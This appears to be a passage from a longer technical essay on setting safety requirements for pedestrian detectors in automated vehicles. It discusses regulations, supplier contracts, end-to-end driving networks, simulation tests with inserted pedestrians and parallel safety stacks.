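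The draft that negotiators approved in January requires an automated system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on a track and on the road, and monitoring after release. A meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs explains that the drafts rely more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests. A later proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document each simulation tool's coverage and limits. The specimen's closed-loop tests would need that information even without the proposal.

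A manufacturer could therefore use something like the specimen as one part of its safety case. The approval authority would then have to judge whether one failure in 100,000 encounters is good enough, with no official figure to compare it with. Authorities in different countries could decide differently, and because they recognise each other's approvals, the most lenient decision could apply in all those countries. Shared guidance on what counts as sufficient evidence would reduce this risk. UN negotiators were due to consider a draft at their September 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

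Some older rules do contain numbers. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a system with a top speed of 60 km/h to detect at least 46 m ahead. At that speed, the car in the example would have ten frames to confirm a pedestrian, so it could miss her in the first six and still confirm her in time. The regulation doesn't specify how often the detector must succeed within that range.

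European Union Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the type-approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for the whole vehicle. The specimen's limit is also derived from a rate of one in 10 million hours, but that rate counts serious collisions from a single kind of failure. A company would have to divide the European figure among all the ways its car could kill someone before it could set a target for the detector.

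The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a standard similar to the UN's, careful and competent human drivers, and provides for monitoring vehicles in use. The Act itself sets no detection rate and leaves the detail to safety principles and regulations made under it. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The US federal government generally does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate or seek a recall afterwards. The United States voted for the UN rules under the second treaty, from 1998, which does not include mutual recognition. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), each country must then implement the rules through its own regulatory process, so the vote alone places no duty on Waymo or Zoox. For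 now, the closest American counterpart to the specimen's breach clause is a state's power to suspend a company's permits, which California used against Cruise in October 2023.

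## Whether to set requirements on the detector or on the whole system

The specimen puts its limits on the detector, while most of the laws on automated driving put theirs on the whole car. A company that has to satisfy the law anyway could ask why the detector needs a requirement of its own. The argument for a closed-loop requirement has four premises:

1. A detection error harms people only through a decision about how to drive.
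2. The effect of an error depends on the planner, the car's speed and the scene.
3. Conditions on the road differ from those in the tests.
4. Every change to the detector or the planner alters which errors matter or how often they occur.

If all of these are true, the detector seems to need a closed-loop requirement.

### What would make the premises false

It is hard to dispute that harm comes through decisions, but people make some of those decisions. In a car with a supervising driver, the driver may see a pedestrian on the screen and assume that the car will brake. If the planner then does not respond to the pedestrian, a correct detection has made the driver less careful. The premise would be false only if an error could hurt someone without changing the behavior of the car or anyone around it.

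The claim that the effect depends on planner, speed and scene would be false if each detector caused the same amount of harm in every car. The CARLA correlation study is evidence against a strong version of the claim, since ordinary scores predicted driving results fairly well, but all 16 of its detectors fed the same planner. A better test would run the same detectors with several planners at several speeds. If the detectors' ranking never changed, an ordinary score would be enough to choose between them. It still wouldn't give the limit on misses, because a faster car can safely lose fewer frames.

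A nearly perfect detector would make the dependence unimportant. If it never missed a pedestrian for more than one frame in a row, it would satisfy the specimen's table at every speed and distance where the car can stop at all.

Conditions in use would match test conditions if a car drove only in a small, closed area that engineers had sampled completely, such as a shuttle route on a fenced site. On public roads, conditions can differ from those in the tests, and the National Academies committee points out that error rates can rise even without new kinds of object, because rare situations may become more common. Suppose a detector fails in 1% of daytime encounters with pedestrians and 10% of those at night. If a tenth of the test encounters are at night, its overall failure rate in the tests is 1.9%. In winter, when perhaps four in ten encounters happen in the dark, the rate is 4.6%, although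 the detector and the individual scenes are the same. Separate limits for day and night solve this problem, but they don't help with smoke if the tests didn't include it.

The premise about changes is too strong, because some changes are harmless. If a new planner always brakes a tenth of a second sooner than the old one, the detector can keep its old limit on misses. It may need a stricter limit on false detections, because the car will also brake sooner for objects that aren't there. Still, the National Academies committee warns in its research agenda chapter that small changes can have "very large effects on system behavior", and Waymo's school-bus fault began with a change to the prediction software. A company could test the premise by recalculating its limits for the last 20 releases. If the limits hardly changed, it could recalculate less often.

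Even with that correction, the premises don't show that the detector needs its own requirement. Someone could accept all four and still test only the whole car, which also makes decisions, meets new conditions and changes with every update. The argument must also show that a limit on the detector exposes dangerous faults earlier or more cheaply than whole-car tests. Most of the disagreement is about that claim.

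### A specification that doesn't change with the customer

A company that makes only detectors needs to know what to build. If it sells the same detector to five carmakers whose planners require different performance, it has five targets to meet, and any of them may change when a carmaker updates its software. With a fixed specification for the detector, an independent laboratory can test it once, and a court can establish after a crash whether the supplier delivered what it promised.

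UN Regulation No. 157 contains a requirement of this kind, a detection range of 46 m that is the same for every planner. The National Academies committee comes close to the position in finding 3-8, which says that learned components must "maintain verified levels of accuracy" throughout the operational domain. But the committee also wants much lower error rates in scenarios where an error could do more harm, and it would trade accuracy against safeguards elsewhere in the design. It therefore supports a firm specification for the component that takes the rest of the car into account.

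The time needed for repeated testing is a weak argument for a fixed specification. If five customers each updated their planner four times a year, the supplier would have to run the specimen's simulated encounters 20 times. At five hours a run on 1,000 machines, that would take just over four days. The supplier would also need a copy of each customer's planner, which is a bigger obstacle because carmakers have commercial reasons to keep their planners secret.

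A contract can get around this by stating the planner's tolerance as an assumption. For the invented car in the 40 m example, it might contain two promises:

- The supplier promises that its software will confirm a pedestrian within seven frames of her coming into view, in all but one of 100,000 encounters.
- The carmaker promises that the brakes will act within 0.3 s of confirmation, at 6 m/s², and that the car will never go so fast that it needs an earlier confirmation.

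Seven frames last 0.7 s, so with the 0.3 s delay the car travels for one second before it brakes. The carmaker can then calculate the distance it needs:

distance = v × 1 + v² ÷ (2 × 6)

| Car's speed | Nearest point at which a pedestrian may come into view |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 14 m |
| 50 km/h | 30 m |
| 60 km/h | 40 m |
| 70 km/h | 51 m |

The supplier's promise is the same in every row, and it stays the same if a planner update delays braking by another 0.2 s. But a car that was safe at 50 km/h with a clear view of 30 m then has to slow to 47 km/h. The carmaker can calculate the new speed without showing anyone its planner.

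A contract covers only the assumptions its writers thought of. Uber's software in Tempe would have met a seven-frame limit despite its changing labels, so a supplier and a carmaker could both have complied with the contract above and the crash could still have happened. The contract would also need to limit how often a label may change, or require the planner to tolerate such changes.

Some suppliers now sell the planner together with perception. *Driving Change* (Fabris, 2025), a presentation by the British developer Wayve, describes a system "built for any vehicle". A funding announcement on the website of Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan also describes a single platform for many vehicles and brands. The supplier of such a system knows its own planner's tolerance, but brakes vary between vehicles. In the 40 m example, a van that can brake at only 5 m/s² has 11 frames to spare at 50 km/h instead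 of 14. The contract therefore still needs a promise about braking.

A supplier can thus use the same specification for every customer, but that specification can't guarantee safety for every way a customer might use the detector.

### The case for deriving the limit from driving

Salay and colleagues take the closed-loop position when they derive a limit on missed detections from how a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Topan and colleagues at NVIDIA also take this position, counting only camera errors that are relevant to a lane change. Its main advantage is that engineers can focus on the errors that could hurt someone. They can also choose the easiest remedy, which may be a lower speed or a faster tracker instead of a better detector.

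The main danger is that a derivation can look exact but be wrong. The York lane-keeping case gives recall and precision targets to three decimal places, but its arithmetic doesn't support them. A test of the whole car could reveal that the detector was inadequate even if nobody had found the mistake. This is a good reason to test both the detector and the whole car, as the specimen does, but some developers want to keep only the whole-car test.

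### Requirements on the vehicle alone

The public cares whether cars hit people, not which component failed. Waymo claims in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that its cars have had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, based on more than 100 million driverless miles. The figure is Waymo's own, but it measures the outcome the public cares about, and a detection score could not replace it.

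Waymo has long favoured rules for the system as a whole. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) calls for regulation based on a comprehensive safety case, and its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) announces the criteria the company uses to decide whether its system is ready. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, goes further. In the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), he said, according to a transcript, that "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions".

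Rules for the whole vehicle also leave engineers free to redesign its parts. Waymo says that early developers had separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and handling traffic lights, and that this system became impossible to maintain. Waymo now uses fewer, larger models. A law that set a minimum recall for the pedestrian module would have discouraged that change, or would have applied to a module that no longer existed.

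The chief difficulty with setting requirements only on the whole car is proving before release that the car meets them. Topan and colleagues put the target for fatal failures at about one in 10 million to 100 million hours, which is more than any pre-production fleet can drive. A company therefore has to get most of its evidence from simulation, which is convincing only if it reproduces the errors that perception makes on real roads. So the company has to study those errors even if its only formal requirement is on the car.

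A detector fault also takes a long time to show up in crash rates after release. Suppose a fault raises a fleet's rate of serious crashes by 10%, from a known rate of one per 10 million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the company must drive about 6.4 billion miles, enough to expect about 640 crashes at the old rate. At 2 million miles a week, that would take about 60 years.

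Supporters of whole-system requirements can reply that the company should count something more frequent than crashes. Waymo has an automated "Critic" that examines the millions of miles its cars drive each week and flags poor driving, from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking. This still measures the whole car, and it responds much faster than a crash rate. But it flags behaviour, so it may overlook detector misses that didn't affect the car's driving.

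The objection about redesign is strong against detection figures in law but much weaker against figures in a company's own safety case. The company can replace those figures when it replaces the detector, provided that the new requirement covers the same failures. For a car with a separate detector, it is probably best for the regulator to set limits on the vehicle and for the company to set limits on the detector as part of showing that the vehicle meets the regulator's limits.

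### Cars trained from sensors to steering

This arrangement is harder to apply to an end-to-end system, in which a single training process adjusts every step from sensor input to driving decision. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy writes that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Gradients determine how training adjusts each part of the network. A bad steering decision during training can therefore change how the network processes camera images, and retraining may alter detection and planning together.

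A self-driving system can be trained end to end and still have separate parts, as Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He adds that there is "no consensus yet" on whether a system should be a single component. The four developers below have made different choices, and their descriptions of their own systems are partly marketing.

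| Developer | What decides how to drive | Does it produce an object list? | Is there a separate check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A model with several parts, trained end to end | Yes, alongside learned features | A learned layer checks every planned path |
| Tesla | One network from sensors to steering and acceleration | As an auxiliary output | Two copies of the network check each other |
| Wayve | One end-to-end network | Unclear | A "safety expert sub-system", with few public details |
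| NVIDIA | An end-to-end stack | The parallel stack has its own perception | A conventional stack runs in parallel |

In Waymo's cars, one part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and "embeddings", which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns for itself. A second part uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to interpret unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane is clear. A third part uses both outputs to predict how traffic will move and plan a path.

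A separate layer then compares the path with physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer independent, but also describes it as AI-based, and doesn't say whether it detects objects itself. In its 2025 post, Waymo says the model's explicit objects make it possible to validate decisions as the car drives. If the layer relies on those objects, its check will leave out any pedestrian the model failed to list.

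Elluswamy said in a 2025 talk that Tesla's network no longer uses explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries to drive. He called the interface between perception and planning "ill-defined" and said it can lose critical information. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) reported in June 2026 that driverless Tesla taxis were operating in Austin, Houston and Dallas. Each car has two computers, each running a copy of the network. This protects against a failed chip, but both copies will tend to miss the same pedestrian.

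Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company replaces the conventional stack with one network. But Understanding AI found a safety sub-system in Wayve's diagram, and a 2024 post by Wayve describing an "Emergency Reflex" that could use additional sensors. Wayve and Uber launched supervised rides in the UK in September 2026, according to the University of Warwick's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026).

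NVIDIA pairs its end-to-end stack, which runs a model called Alpamayo, with a conventional perception and planning stack that it describes as safety-certified. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which has a human driver, the end-to-end stack does the core driving and the conventional one provides what NVIDIA calls "safety guardrails". Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that the full system also includes a "policy and safety evaluator". NVIDIA doesn't explain on its product page which stack prevails when the two disagree.

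Waymo objects to relying on one network because it may report or do something unfounded with nothing to stop it. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate." Elluswamy answers that separate modules are easier to debug but limit how well the car can drive. Neither claim settles what a detection requirement should be for a system that relies on one network. Engineers have at least three options.

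### Probing the network's internal outputs

An end-to-end network can produce an object list as an extra output. Elluswamy says Tesla's network can report vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, and describe the scene in words. Engineers could apply the seven-frame limit to the object list, as they would to an ordinary detector.

But the network's driving doesn't have to depend on its list. It may brake for a pedestrian it hasn't listed, or fail to brake for one it has. Suppose the list omits the pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 test encounters, and the car brakes too late in 10. If only two encounters involve both failures, omissions account for a fifth of the late braking, and a limit on them would do little to make the car safer. Waymo's system has the same problem to some degree, because its planning part receives embeddings as well as objects. Understanding AI notes that engineers can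 check whether Waymo's perception module finds every object it should. That check is valuable, but a perfect list doesn't guarantee that the embeddings are right.

Most of the evidence that probing works is about diagnosis. Elluswamy gives the example of a Tesla that parks too close to another car. Engineers can check the network's three-dimensional reconstruction to see whether it misjudged the geometry. Motional, another self-driving developer, worked with MIT researchers on the Concept-Wrapper Network, a method for making a driving network's internal calculations easier to interpret. A safety requirement would also need a measured link between the probed output and the car's behaviour. The National Academies committee warns that methods for explaining a network's outputs take a lot of human labour and don't yet scale well.

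### Inserting objects into the sensor data

Engineers can instead test the network without looking inside it. They run the same simulated drive twice, once as recorded and once with a pedestrian added to the camera images and any other sensor data. The car passes if it brakes in time for the pedestrian and doesn't brake in the run without her. This resembles hypothetical-object probing, except that the object goes into the sensor data instead of the planner's list.

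The test defines a miss as a failure to respond. It can't distinguish a network that didn't detect the pedestrian from one that detected her and responded wrongly, but the risk to her is the same. The specimen's deadline could become a deadline for the start of braking, with the same limit of one failure in 100,000 encounters. Engineers would find it somewhat harder to identify the cause of a failure, though probing the failed cases could partly make up for this.

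Developers already have the tools for this. Tesla has altered a recording of an ordinary highway drive so that a neighbouring vehicle cuts in front of the car, with the rest of the scene unchanged. It has also replayed a clip in which an earlier version of its software passed too close to a man walking his dog at night, and the newer version gave him more room. Topan and colleagues describe similar software that rebuilds a recorded street in three dimensions and adds new road users. They also calculate "safety zones" to identify which obstacles matter to a driving task, which could help engineers decide where to insert the pedestrian.

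These demonstrations show what the tools can do, but they don't establish that a network responds to an inserted pedestrian as it would to a real one. Tesla trains its simulator on the same dataset as its driving network. If that dataset contains few people on mobility scooters, the simulator may draw them badly and the network may detect them badly, so the test could miss the problem. That risk would be greater if the developer also trained the driving network on the generated scenes used in the test. The research blog kashyap7x describes World Engine, which generates rare cut-ins and near-misses for training.

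One could check the simulation's realism by replacing a real pedestrian in a recording with a simulated one and comparing when the car starts to brake in each version. If the times usually differ by more than a frame or two, the test is too inaccurate to support a seven-frame limit.

### Running a second detector in parallel

The remaining option is to give the car a conventional detector that can trigger the brakes if the end-to-end network doesn't. This detector has an object list and a simple planner, so engineers can apply the specimen to it with few changes. Its target can also be looser than the whole car's. If the end-to-end network fails in one encounter in 1,000 and the parallel detector catches 99% of those failures in time, the car fails in one encounter in 100,000.

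Splitting the requirement this way means that neither part has to reach one failure per 100,000 encounters by itself, but it doesn't reduce the amount of testing. To show with 95% confidence that the parallel detector catches 99% of the failures, engineers need a sample of 299 failures, and the detector must catch all of them. At one failure per 1,000 encounters, collecting that sample takes about 300,000 encounters, as many as testing the combined system directly.

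The parallel system should be able to add braking but not cancel it. In one of Elluswamy's examples, a car ahead spun out of control, hit a barrier and bounced back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla had begun to brake at about 4 m/s² before the car hit the barrier, while the car was still moving away from the Tesla's path. A conventional planner that extended the car's current motion would have predicted no conflict, and it might have released the brakes if it could override the network. Like redundant sensors, a system that can only add braking has the drawback of more needless braking.

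NVIDIA's design is the clearest commercial example, and NVIDIA says that the parallel stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The Mercedes-Benz CLA has earned a top safety award from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme. The award is evidence that the whole car performs well in standard tests, but it doesn't measure how often the conventional stack catches a pedestrian whom the end-to-end stack missed. A requirement on the parallel detector would have to specify that share.
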